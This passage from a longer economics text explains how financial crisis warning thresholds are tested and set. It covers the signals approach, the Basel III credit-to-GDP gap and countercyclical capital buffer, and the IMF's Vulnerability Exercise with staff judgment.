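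Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated crises that occurred half the time, regardless of the indicators, then fitted a probit model and chose the best cutoff. The model's true usefulness was zero, but its measured usefulness was 0.055 with 100 observations, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 10,000.

### Testing indicators against luck

El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013), in *Predicting financial crises*, developed significance tests for the signals approach. The tests compare each indicator's score with the scores it could get if it were unrelated to crises. They applied the tests to currency and banking crises in the 20 countries of the original studies, to Alessi and Detken's costly booms and to the euro debt crises.

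For currency and banking crises, El-Shagi and colleagues kept the real indicators and simulated new crisis dates. They cut the record of crises into 12-month blocks, each covering all the countries, and joined randomly drawn blocks into a new history. They then shuffled the crisis histories among countries, so Mexico's indicators might be paired with Finland's crises. The simulated crises are about as frequent and as clustered as the real ones, but the indicators can predict them only by luck.

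Booms last several quarters, so they simulated booms one quarter at a time. The probability of a boom depended on whether the country was already in one and on how many other countries were. Neither method suits the euro crises, which form a single wave, so for those they kept the real crises and simulated the indicators. They used a statistical model that reproduced each indicator's average, volatility and persistence, and the movements that countries shared.

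Each test uses 10,000 artificial samples, with new thresholds chosen in every one. An indicator passes at the 5 percent level if fewer than 5 percent of the artificial samples give a score as good as the real one. Repeating the search for the best threshold in each artificial sample accounts for the advantage of searching. A further test checks whether a whole set of indicators could have done so well by luck, to account for trying many indicators.

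Significance tests supported much of the signals approach. With thresholds chosen by a loss function, 54 of the 101 indicators passed at the 5 percent level, whereas about five would be expected to pass by chance. For currency crises, the real exchange rate, exports, reserves, output and share prices passed, while imports and the ratio of lending to deposit rates failed.

The table shows results for indexes that combine the indicators. The usefulness scores have a maximum of 0.5, or 0.4 for booms. "Chance by luck" is the share of artificial samples that did at least as well.

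| Type of crisis | Usefulness in sample | Chance by luck | Usefulness out of sample | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.17 | under 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| Banking | 0.18 | 0.2% | 0.13 | under 0.1% |
| Costly booms | 0.15 | 1.0% | 0.20 | under 0.1% |
| Euro debt | 0.44 | under 0.1% | 0.36 | 39% |

The currency index's out-of-sample score is very unlikely to be luck, but it is only about a quarter of the in-sample score, which is too low to be very useful. The index for booms did better out of sample partly because the long boom before 2008 dominated the test period.

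Minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio gave weaker results. In sample, the combined indexes for banking and euro debt crises were not statistically significant. The euro index had a ratio of 0.007, but 11 percent of the artificial samples had ratios at least as low. This happens because the search often finds an extreme threshold with almost no false alarms. For currency crises from 1996 to mid-2003, the index fitted this way gave only eight signals, spread over three of 24 crises.

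A high score can also be weak evidence of predictive power when all the crises belong to one wave. In the euro data, a country's net foreign assets had a usefulness of 0.19, higher than that of the combined index for currency crises, but 98 percent of the artificial samples scored at least as high. The indicator separated countries that were always weak from those that were always strong, and its movements over time did not help predict crises.

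The result in the last row of the table depends on how luck is defined. In the out-of-sample test for the euro, the artificial indicators kept the real global movements and the lasting differences between countries. El-Shagi and colleagues think these explain most of what happened, since a global shock hit countries that were already vulnerable. The artificial indicators therefore did about as well as the real ones. When El-Shagi and colleagues stopped holding the country differences fixed, most of the indicators that had passed in sample also passed out of sample.

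Michaelides, Tsionas and Xidonas (2019), in *A Bayesian signals approach for the detection of crises*, raise three objections to these tests. The theory behind the resampling holds only for large samples, and the simulations don't allow for structural breaks, which are changes in how the economy behaves. The tests also give the probability that a useless indicator gets a good score, not the probability that an indicator with a good score is useless. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate indicators work and all 20 pass the test. With a 5 percent error rate, four of the 80 useless ones also pass by luck, so four of the 24 that pass, or 17 percent, are useless.

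### Thresholds that move as data arrive

A threshold fitted to few crises can shift when new data arrive. Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested this with Lo Duca and Peltonen's logit model of systemic financial crises in 28 countries. Every quarter from early 2005 to mid-2009, they re-estimated the model using only the data available by then and recalculated the best probability cutoff. For an official who considers a missed crisis four times as bad as a false alarm (μ = 0.8), the cutoff varied between 13 and 28 percent.

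A country with a steady crisis probability of 20 percent would have triggered an alarm in some quarters and not in others because the cutoff moved, which a finance minister would find hard to explain. Sarlin and von Schweinitz attribute most of this movement to noise. They found no systematic link between it and the arrival of new crises, which could reasonably have changed the cutoff. The cutoffs moved less in Berg and Pattillo's model of currency crises, which were spread more evenly over time.

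### Fixing the cutoff in advance

If a model gives accurate probabilities, the cutoff can come from preferences alone. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed crisis and q the probability of a crisis. An official who warns has an expected loss of (1 − q)F, and one who stays silent has an expected loss of qM. Warning is better when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (F + M)

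If a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, the probability cutoff is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. In Sarlin's weights, this cutoff is 1 − μ. The rule is equivalent to acting when the expected damage prevented exceeds the cost of acting, because the net loss from a miss is the damage that action would have prevented minus the cost of acting. With Alessi and Detken's weights, the cutoff at θ = 0.5 equals the base rate, so it still changes whenever the estimated base rate does.

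The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a crisis follows in 20 percent of the cases where the model estimates a 20 percent probability. Sarlin and von Schweinitz state this assumption. If the model's probabilities are half the true risk, an official with a 20 percent cutoff will not act until the true risk is 40 percent. A cutoff fitted to past data can partly correct for such an error if the error is consistent.

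Their other alternative builds officials' preferences into the estimation by weighting the observations, so that the cutoff is always 50 percent. At μ = 0.8, for example, each pre-crisis observation counts four times as much as a tranquil one, and a case with a true probability of 20 percent gets a weighted probability of 50 percent. But the results are no longer ordinary probabilities, and officials with different preferences need different models.

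The table shows how the three methods did out of sample at μ = 0.8. The loss is the number of false alarms plus four times the number of missed observations.

| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff re-optimized each quarter | 104 | 132 | 60 | 372 |
| Preferences built into the estimation | 113 | 128 | 51 | 332 |
| Cutoff fixed at 20 percent | 117 | 146 | 47 | 334 |
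| Warning every time | 164 | 187 | 0 | 187 |

Both alternatives beat the re-optimized cutoff, but all three methods did much worse than warning every time. The test period included the run-up to the 2008 crisis, so 47 percent of its observations preceded a crisis, compared with 19 percent of those before 2005. With the fixed cutoff, the model gave alarms in 71 percent of pre-crisis observations and 78 percent of tranquil ones. The main problem was therefore the model's probabilities, which a better way of choosing the cutoff could do little to fix.

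Sarlin and von Schweinitz say that their alternatives are nearly always better on average, but the re-optimized cutoff had the lowest loss for two other preferences, μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.95. In simulations with a known process, the alternatives did better slightly more than half the time. Their average score was higher because a badly placed optimized cutoff can perform very poorly, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. The better argument for a fixed cutoff is that only a change in the estimated risk can trigger an alarm.

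### Defenses and their limits

Holding out random months for testing is a poor check on overfitting. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the months, about 22 of the 24 months before each crisis remain in the data used for fitting, so the test months are nearly the same as months used to fit the system. Holding out whole blocks of years, as the IMF team did, avoids most of this problem. The researcher should also exclude from fitting the months just before the block, for a period as long as the crisis window, because crises inside the block determine which signals in those months count as good.

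Each block may still contain only one wave of crises. The euro crises could not be split by years at all, because there was no crisis to fit before Greece's in early 2010, and the data ended too soon after it to show which other countries would avoid a crisis over the next 24 months. El-Shagi and colleagues instead held out one country at a time and applied thresholds fitted to the other ten. This is a weaker test, because the crisis in the held-out country belonged to the same wave as the others.

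Pooling countries provides more crises for fitting a threshold, but it assumes that crises in different countries are alike. Suppose crises tend to follow credit growth above 10 percent in one country and above 25 percent in another. A common threshold of 17 percent would miss crises in the first country and raise false alarms in the second. Using percentiles of each country's history helps if the countries differ only in their normal level of credit growth, but not if one country's crises come from bank lending and another's from government debt.

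Ferrari and Pirovano found evidence for the objection in 15 European Union countries. When they allowed for differences between countries, the average hit rate across 44 indicators rose from 56 to 62 percent and the average false alarm rate fell from 33 to 28 percent. More flexible thresholds usually fit past data better, so some of this gain may not carry over to new crises. As a compromise, Coudert and Idier (2017) estimate several logit models on pooled data, then combine them using different weights for each country.

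Using fewer indicators reduces the risk that one will pass by chance. With five independent noise indicators instead of 15, the chance that at least one passes falls from 54 to 23 percent. This works only if researchers choose the five before looking at the results. The number of parameters they estimate also matters, as the fragile results of Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model showed.

Knedlik and von Schweinitz took the opposite approach for the euro, combining as many meaningful indicators as they could and weighting them equally. They reasoned that the next debt crisis might come from a different imbalance, and that five crises in one wave could not show which indicators would matter then. Equal weights did about as well as fitted ones, even on the data used for fitting.

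Thresholds can also be ranges. Ferrari and Pirovano average an indicator over the period from 12 to 5 quarters before a crisis and put a confidence interval around that average. They do the same for quiet periods, and for countries that escaped a crisis while others were approaching one. The danger zone starts at the lower end of the pre-crisis interval, and the normal zone stops at the higher of the other two intervals' upper ends. If the normal zone stops at 4 and the danger zone starts at 6, a reading of 5 gives a mild warning. If the normal zone instead stops at 7, a reading of 6.5 lies in both zones and may well be a false alarm.

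These intervals show uncertainty about averages, so they understate how much individual readings vary. More data would narrow the intervals even if readings before crises still overlapped just as much with normal ones. A range for the cutoff itself would be more direct. With Lo Duca and Peltonen's model, an official could examine a country more closely when the predicted probability is between 13 and 28 percent, and raise the alarm only above 28 percent.

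## The credit gap and the Basel III capital buffer

In 2010 a warning threshold became part of international bank regulation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer in Basel III, its revision of those standards after the 2008 crisis. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use when the boom ends badly. Capital is the money a bank has from its shareholders and retained profits, so it can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

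The buffer's main purpose is to keep credit flowing in a crisis. A bank that takes losses while holding only the required capital has to raise more or lend less, and if many banks lend less at once, the recession gets worse. Lowering the requirement makes it easier for banks to keep lending. The buffer may also restrain the boom by making credit more expensive, but the Committee treats that as a side benefit.

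National authorities normally set the buffer between 0 and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. At 2.5 percent, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs an extra $2.5 billion of capital. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Authorities announce increases up to a year in advance, while cuts take effect immediately. The regime began in January 2016 and applied in full from January 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee guiding principles for operationalisation of sectoral countercyclical capital buffers* (2019).

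### From credit gap to capital requirement

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives every country the same formula as a starting point, which it calls the guide. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide total credit to households and non-financial businesses by GDP. This includes bonds and loans from foreign lenders, because banks can suffer from a credit boom they did not finance.
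2. Subtract the ratio's long-run trend. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.
3. Convert the gap into a buffer.

The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through economic data. If c is the credit-to-GDP ratio and m is its trend, the filter chooses the values of m that minimize

Σ(cₜ − mₜ)² + λ Σ[(mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) − (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)]²

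The first sum penalizes a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalizes changes in its slope. A higher λ therefore gives a straighter trend. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 to separate business cycles from the trend in quarterly data. The guide uses 400,000, which is about 4⁴ times as much and corresponds to a credit cycle four times as long as the business cycle.

The filter is also one-sided, meaning that each quarter's trend uses only data up to that quarter, because an official in 2006 could not have known the figures for 2007.

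The guide calls for no buffer when the gap is below 2 points and the full 2.5 percent when it is 10 points or more. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A credit gap of 6 percentage points gives a buffer of 2.5 × 4/8, or 1.25 percent. The Committee works through the calculation of the gap for the United Kingdom, and the last column here shows the buffer calculated with the formula.

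| Quarter | Credit/GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, fourth | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The British crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. Even with this successful warning, the maximum buffer would have taken effect only in that same quarter if banks had been given a full year's notice.

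On this sliding scale, a gap of 2.1 points corresponds to a buffer of only 0.03 percent, so a false alarm just above the lower threshold costs banks almost nothing.

### Where the thresholds came from

The Basel Committee credits Borio and Lowe's *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2002) with first showing that the credit gap could predict banking crises. Their research that year covered 34 countries and 38 crises between 1970 and 1999. They adapted the signals approach by measuring how far credit had risen above its trend over several years instead of how fast it had grown in one. They also set thresholds in percentage points rather than percentiles of each country's history, so an official could apply them without future data.

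A credit gap above 4 points signaled 79 percent of crises at a horizon of one year, with false alarms in about 18 percent of other years. At three years, it signaled the same share with slightly fewer false alarms. Also requiring share prices to be at least 40 percent above trend cut the false alarm rate at three years to about 3 percent, but reduced the share of crises signaled to 55 percent. The Basel III guide leaves out asset prices because they tend to fall back toward their trend well before a crisis, so including them would release the buffer too early.

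In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared the credit gap with other indicators, including GDP growth, bank profits and property prices. Their data covered 36 countries and started in 1960 at the earliest. As in the later BIS rule for red alerts, they looked for the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises. A crisis counted as caught if there was a signal in the three years before it. The credit gap had the lowest ratio of any indicator that met the two-thirds condition.

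| Credit gap threshold | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 4 points | 83% | 29% | 0.35 |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 8 points | 69% | 16% | 0.23 |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 12 points | 53% | 8% | 0.14 |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

The 1998 rule would have set the threshold at 14 points and missed more than half the crises in this table. The two-thirds requirement sets it at 10 points, which catches 24 of 36 crises, exactly two thirds. Requiring half would have set it at 12 points, and requiring three quarters would have set it at 6. The upper threshold therefore depends as much on the choice of two thirds as on the data.

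The Committee chose 2 points for a different purpose, which was to give banks time to build up capital gradually before a major crisis. It wanted the gap to cross this lower threshold two or three years before the crisis but to stay below it in normal times. The threshold meets the first requirement much better than the second, since the gap exceeded 2 points in 38 percent of the observations that no crisis followed.

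These ratios are not comparable with those from 1998, because Drehmann and colleagues count hits by crisis and false alarms by quarter. This improves the score of an indicator with scattered signals much more than that of the credit gap, because the gap's signals come in long runs.

The Basel Committee fitted the thresholds of 2 and 10 points partly to the 2008 crisis. It wanted an upper threshold low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, including the American one. There is a stronger case that the gap itself passed a test on new data, because Borio and Lowe had recommended it five years before the crisis. According to the Committee's later figures, the US gap was above Borio and Lowe's 4-point threshold from 2001, and the British gap was above it from late 2005.

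The gap gave little or no warning in some other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland, because their banks lost money mainly on lending abroad. It averaged −11 points in Germany in the year before its 2007 crisis and only 1 point in Switzerland. Basel III deals with part of this problem by basing each bank's buffer on where its borrowers are. If a German bank has 30 percent of its loans in the United States, where the buffer is 2.5 percent, and the rest in countries with no buffer, it must hold a buffer of 0.75 percent.

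### Does the gap work in real time?

A trend drawn through data up to 2001 can look quite different from one drawn through data up to 2010. If a rise in credit that first looks excessive turns out to be the start of a lasting change, the later trend passes closer to it. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, measured this effect for the United States from 1980 to 2010 by comparing the gap an official would have calculated each quarter with the gap calculated from the full data.

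With λ at 400,000, the real-time and full-data gaps had opposite signs 27 percent of the time. The typical revision was about three quarters as large as the typical movement in the gap itself. Edge and Meisenzahl supposed that officials would act when the gap was in the top tenth of its history. Only 40 percent of the real-time readings in the top tenth were still there with the full data. The opposite error was rare, since 91 percent of the readings in the top tenth with the full data had also been there in real time. Almost all the revisions came from changes in the estimated trend, not from corrections to the figures for credit or GDP.

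Several versions of the gap gave false alarms by this standard between 2001 and 2003. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2 percent buffer imposed at the end of 2001, just as a recession was ending, could have reduced bank lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. At the upper end, which assumes that banks would also have added a safety margin of their own, real lending would have shrunk over the following year instead of staying flat.

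Drehmann and colleagues call this critique misleading, because officials cannot use future data and what matters is whether the real-time gap predicts crises. When they calculated the gap with hindsight, it did no better overall. Its noise-to-signal ratio at its best threshold was 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the real-time version. Hindsight helped slightly in a smaller sample with complete data for all the indicators.

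This is a good reply if the gap is only meant to predict crises, because a real-time gap can differ from the final one and still be a good warning. But early alarms are still a problem. The US gap averaged 7.5 points in 2001 and 8.8 in 2003, so buffers under the guide would have been about 1.7 and 2.1 percent, four to six years before the crisis. Drehmann and colleagues point out that many supposedly false alarms are really early ones. Being early is less of a problem for a capital buffer than for an interest rate rise, since the capital would still have been there in 2007 if officials had kept the requirement in place.

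### High readings in a recession

Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, argue that the guide could make recessions worse. When GDP falls, the credit-to-GDP ratio rises even if credit doesn't change. Credit may also keep growing for a while, as companies draw on loans that banks have already promised them. In annual data for 1986 to 2009, the gap was negatively correlated with GDP growth in six of seven large economies. The correlation was −0.58 in the United Kingdom and −0.21 on average. Repullo and Saurina estimate that the British gap was 29.9 percentage points in 2009, during a deep recession, far above the threshold for the maximum buffer.

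They suggest using credit growth instead, which was positively correlated with GDP growth in all seven countries. But credit growth is a weaker warning indicator. Drehmann and colleagues found that at the threshold where it predicted two thirds of crises, its false alarm rate was 22 percent, twice that of the credit gap. They also argue that the buffer is meant to protect banks from the buildup of risk, not to smooth the business cycle. Credit booms last much longer than ordinary expansions, so an indicator that follows them will often be out of step with GDP.

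Both sides agree that officials can't use the gap to decide when to release the buffer. Drehmann and colleagues found no reliable alternative. None of the economic or banking indicators they tried marked the start of at least two thirds of crises. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky companies pay, crossed one threshold at the start of three of the four crises with data, but were just as likely to cross it at other times. The Committee therefore leaves the release to the authorities' judgment and tells them to act promptly.

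Repullo and Saurina expected even a well-meaning authority to release too little of the buffer in a downturn, and to release it too late. A supervisor worried about bank failures might not want to reduce capital requirements, and investors might take a release as a sign that conditions were worse than they had thought.

### Choosing the trend

In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton shows that the filter can create patterns that are not in the underlying data. He also shows that its values at the end of a sample, the only ones a policymaker can use, behave differently from those in the middle. When he estimates λ statistically, he usually gets a value far below even 1,600. He recommends using a regression to predict each value from four consecutive earlier ones, and defining the gap as the difference between the actual value and the prediction.

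Drehmann and Yetman argue in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* that a credit gap should be judged by how well it predicts crises. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises* reports that Hamilton's method did poorly when researchers fitted a separate regression for each country. When all countries shared the same coefficients, it did slightly better than the Basel gap, with about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

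A rejoinder, *Measuring the Credit Gap*, points out that with λ at 400,000 the filter produces almost a straight line, and that a straight line predicts crises at least as well. Drehmann and colleagues had found a straight line slightly worse, but they fitted it to only the latest 15 years of data. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best λ was much lower than 400,000, a result that did not depend on the 2008 crisis.

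Hamilton is probably right about the filter's statistical flaws, but they seem to matter little for average performance, because several quite different trends give similar scores. This supports using credit as an indicator, but it gives less support to the buffer guide. If two trends do equally well on average but put the same country's gap at 1 point and 7 points, an official can't use the scores to decide whether the buffer should be zero or 1.6 percent.

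A very smooth trend also responds slowly to changes in credit. It rises during a boom and keeps rising for some time after credit has started to fall. The British trend rose from 110 percent of GDP at the start of 1999 to 150 percent in mid-2009. Suppose credit then falls to 130 percent of GDP. The gap is −20 points, although credit is still well above its trend of ten years earlier. If a new boom adds 3 points a year to the ratio while the trend rises by 1, the gap takes 11 years to reach the lower threshold.

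Japan's banking crisis began in 1992, and its credit gap was still around −15 points more than a decade later. In the United Kingdom, Spain and Ireland, the gap stayed far below zero for years after 2008. It was reasonable to expect no new credit boom in those countries soon, but if one had started, the gap would have been slow to signal it.

### Guided discretion

Authorities must calculate the guide and take it into account, but the Committee never intended the formula to set the buffer automatically. Authorities can consider other evidence and choose a different buffer if they explain why. Supporters call this guided discretion. The guide makes it harder for an authority to avoid unpopular action during a boom, while discretion allows it to disregard a reading that makes no sense. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts that many of their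 points have merit but says that some mistake the indicator's role, which is only to inform the decision.

Authorities have set buffers both above and below the level implied by the guide. Hong Kong stayed close to it, raising its buffer to 2.5 percent by January 2019, when its gap was large enough for the maximum. China's gap reached about 30 points in 2016, one of the highest readings anywhere, but China set the rate at zero when it introduced its buffer in 2020. Canada also kept the rate at zero when its gap was above 10 points, and relied instead on a separate buffer for its largest banks. The United Kingdom's gap was well below zero, which implied no buffer under the guide, but the Bank of England had a 1 percent buffer in place from November 2018. The United States has never raised its buffer above zero, which was consistent with the guide for most of the period.

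These decisions are hard to evaluate. China has not had a banking crisis of the kind the gap is meant to predict, but this may be because its government controls the largest banks and can support them before they fail. An authority also risks little by explaining why it overrode the guide, since nobody can show at the time that the explanation is wrong.

### The releases of 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of releasing the buffer. In March 2020 the United Kingdom cut its rate from 1 percent to zero, Sweden from 2.5 percent to zero, Norway from 2.5 to 1 percent and Hong Kong from 2 to 1 percent. Germany cancelled a first buffer of 0.25 percent that was due to take effect in July. Output was collapsing while companies borrowed to survive, so the credit-to-GDP ratio jumped, as Repullo and Saurina had warned. Authorities ignored the ratio and acted within weeks, so the late release that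 Repullo and Saurina feared did not happen this time. But this was an easy case, because the shock was obviously severe and clearly not the banks' fault.

The bigger problem was that most countries had little or no buffer to release when the pandemic began. Their credit gaps had been low or negative, so they had no reason under the guide to build one. Banks need to absorb losses whatever the cause, but a buffer tied to credit booms was of little use in a pandemic.

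### Positive neutral buffers

More authorities have since adopted a positive neutral buffer, which banks hold even when there is no sign of a boom. The Bank of England already had a neutral rate of 1 percent and raised it to 2 percent in December 2019. The Basel Committee supported the practice in 2022 but left it optional. The table lists some of the neutral rates that countries adopted.

| Country | Neutral buffer | In effect from |
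|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1% | January 2023 |
| Sweden | 2% | June 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | July 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2% | May 2024 |
| Ireland | 1.5% | June 2024 |
| Portugal | 0.75% | January 2026 |

Spain introduced a buffer of 0.5 percent in October 2025 and planned to raise it to 1 percent in October 2026. By 2026 the neutral buffer was common in Europe, including in countries where the credit gap had been negative for years.

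Under the original formula, the buffer rate reaches 2 percent when the credit gap is 8.4 percentage points. Countries with a neutral rate of 2 percent now require that much capital even without a warning signal. Crossing the threshold can still justify an increase above the neutral rate, but most of the buffer no longer depends on it.

This shows limited trust in the threshold. A high gap is still a reason to worry, but few of these authorities would now take a low one as a reason to hold no buffer. The change also makes sense if the gap is a good indicator. Even at a threshold of 2 points, it missed 11 percent of past crises, and it was never meant to detect shocks from outside the credit cycle. If extra capital is cheap enough, holding it all the time can be better than waiting for any signal.

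The cost of a positive neutral rate depends on whether regulators reduce other capital requirements. When the Bank of England doubled its neutral rate, regulators planned to reduce some of the fixed requirements on individual banks, so that much of the increase would replace capital that banks always had to hold with capital that officials could release. If a country adds 2 percent without such reductions, its banks bear the cost of the extra capital in every calm year.

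## How the IMF combines model thresholds with staff judgment

The IMF lets its staff depart from its models of country risk, much as Basel III lets authorities depart from the countercyclical capital buffer guide if they explain why. But the IMF keeps most of the resulting ratings confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the staff's judgment helped.

### Two exercises

The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise rates how exposed each country is to a crisis. Its Early Warning Exercise looks for unlikely but severe risks to the world economy and considers how to deal with them. The names are easy to confuse, partly because the IMF once called the country ratings the Early Warning Exercise. *Assessing Country Risk* (Ahuja, Syed and Wiseman 2017), a guide to the IMF's methods, explains the change.

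The Vulnerability Exercise began in 2001 with 43 emerging markets. Its first model, which drew on Berg and Pattillo's work, estimated the risk of a currency crisis. A 2007 revision estimated the risk of sudden stops instead. The IMF added advanced economies in 2009 and low-income countries in 2011. By 2021 the exercise covered 158 countries, according to Wiseman and colleagues, and the ratings also helped the IMF decide where to send technical help.

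For years each group of countries had its own kind of model. For low-income countries, the IMF estimated the risk that an outside shock, such as a natural disaster or a fall in aid, would make output drop sharply. Advanced economies had so few past crises that staff used several separate tools. The models that won the 2021 contest made the ratings easier to compare across groups.

In April 2009 the G20 asked the IMF to run the Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The exercise relies more on scenarios and expert opinion because a threshold cannot be fitted to an event that has never happened. The IMF presents the results privately to its Executive Board and to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors.

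### One country's rating

In 2017 the models for emerging markets and low-income countries used a version of the signals approach. The emerging-market model was fitted to 56 sudden stops in 49 countries between 1993 and 2015. Its indicators covered five sectors: external, public, financial, real (growth and the debts of companies and households) and contagion from abroad. Staff set each threshold to minimize the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, as they did in the 2021 contest. Each indicator scored 1 if its reading was beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise.

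Each indicator's weight is proportional to (1 − z)/z, where z is the sum of its miss rate and false alarm rate. The IMF calls this the signal-to-noise ratio, but it is not the inverse of the 1998 noise-to-signal ratio. Suppose one indicator has a hit rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent, and another has rates of 70 and 30 percent. Kaminsky's index gives the first more than four times the weight of the second (10 against 2.3). The IMF's formula gives the second three times the weight of the first (0.67 against 0.22), so it doesn't favor indicators that seldom signal.

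The table shows the external sector of an invented country, with four indicators.

| Indicator | Miss rate | False alarm rate | z | (1 − z)/z | Share of weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current account deficit | 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 43% | 1 |
| Overvalued currency | 35% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 29% | 0 |
| External debt/exports | 45% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 14% | 1 |
| Foreign reserves | 50% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 14% | 0 |

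The external score is 0.43 + 0.14, or 0.57. Suppose the public, financial, real and contagion scores are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.50. If the weights are 30 percent for the external sector, 20 percent each for the public and financial sectors, and 15 percent each for the real sector and contagion, the overall score is 0.42. The sector weights partly reflect staff judgment about the research literature, so the score already includes some judgment before anyone who works on the country sees it.

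*A Model to Assess the Probabilities of Growth, Fiscal, and Financial Crises* (Basu, Chamon and Crowe, 2017) describes related models that also feed into the exercise. These models correct for indicators that tend to signal together. If the correlation between two indicators' scores is above 0.4, the two share the weight of the better one. In the invented country, this would reduce the combined weight of the current account and the currency from 71 to 60 percent.

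When a country doesn't report an indicator, the model spreads that indicator's weight across the others in proportion to their own weights, so a country can look safer by not reporting a bad number. Without the figure for external debt, for example, the hypothetical country's external score would fall from 0.57 to 0.50.

Basu and colleagues turn a score into a probability by looking at how often crises followed similar scores in the past. They smooth the results and don't allow the probability to fall as the score rises, which rules out dips like the one in Kaminsky's table. A country gets a high rating if the probability is above 15 percent. The line between low and medium is 5 percent for advanced economies but 3 percent for emerging markets, because one of the curves for emerging markets was flat at about 5 percent and a tiny change in it could have changed many ratings.

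None of these cut-offs is based on an estimate of how much harm missed crises and false alarms do. An official who acted only on high ratings would in effect be treating a missed crisis as about six times as bad as a false alarm. The indicator thresholds, which minimize the sum of the two error rates, give missed crises even more weight. If 5 percent of observations precede a crisis, one missed crisis counts as much as 19 false alarms.

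The IMF economists who follow the country, known as the country team, then set the final rating. They can also use simulations of global shocks, such as a sharp slowdown in China. For the newer models, the team sees which variables raised the risk and which past cases looked similar. Ireland's financial risks in 2005, for example, most resembled those of the United Kingdom, Greece and Spain. A team might raise a medium rating to high because it expects an election to block budget cuts, or lower it because the government has just arranged new financing.

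Teams cannot use the same judgment to decide what counts as a crisis. In the older sudden stops model, IMF economists could remove events they considered spurious. Wiseman and colleagues instead used numerical criteria from the literature to keep definitions consistent across countries. These criteria also prevent a team from hiding its own mistakes by changing which events count as crises. Some judgment remains because the banking crisis dates come from Laeven and Valencia, who have to decide which distress and interventions were significant.

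### What judgment can add

A model fitted to past crises can miss a new kind of shock. Basu and colleagues fitted their models for advanced economies to data from 1985 to 2007, and on those data the miss rate and false alarm rate added up to 0.30 on average. For the financial crises of 2008 to 2010 the sum was 0.96, when a model no better than guessing would score 1. The researchers suspect that those crises depended on each country's links to troubled banks in the United States, which the model didn't include. Someone who knew what German banks had bought in the American mortgage market could have raised Germany's rating without any model. The results were better for emerging markets, where the sum for 2008 to 2010 was 0.65 using data only up to 2007.

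Changes in a country's institutions or politics cause a similar problem. If an emerging market lets its currency float, borrows in its own money and makes its central bank independent, a stock market crash that would once have caused a run on its banks may no longer do so. When a country adopts the euro, it gives up its own interest rate policy and becomes more vulnerable to a fall in house prices, but the model's risk estimate rises only once the indicators get worse. After a deep recession, voters may refuse to pay for another bank rescue, which makes the same debts more dangerous.

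Staff can also correct for weaknesses in the data. Balance sheet figures often change for months after their first release, and a small revision can move a reading across its threshold. If the invented country's reserves turned out slightly lower than first reported, its external score could rise from 0.57 to 0.71. The thresholds also sometimes change sharply between rounds, because two quite different values can have almost the same error rates. Basu and colleagues suggest that staff could then choose the value that fits better with the literature.

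These are good reasons to let staff overrule a model, but many can also be used to dismiss a correct warning. For example, a team that believes new institutions have made a country's debts safe will lower the country's risk rating even if that belief is wrong.

### The run-up to 2008

The best evidence on how judgment worked in practice comes from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), which examined the IMF's warnings from 2004 until the crisis. Using data as of September 2007, the Vulnerability Exercise gave a medium or high rating to every emerging market that later asked for an IMF loan program. The evaluators considered this a success and thought the exercise had sharpened the IMF's warnings to those countries.

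That is a hit rate of 100 percent, but the evaluators did not count how many countries with the same ratings never needed a loan. A system that rated every country medium would have had the same hit rate. The published message could be reassuring even when the ratings were right. The Independent Evaluation Office found that most messages to emerging markets were too positive, including those to some of the most crisis-prone countries. In 2007 the IMF's main message on Hungary was that short-term risks had receded, but Hungary needed an IMF loan the next year.

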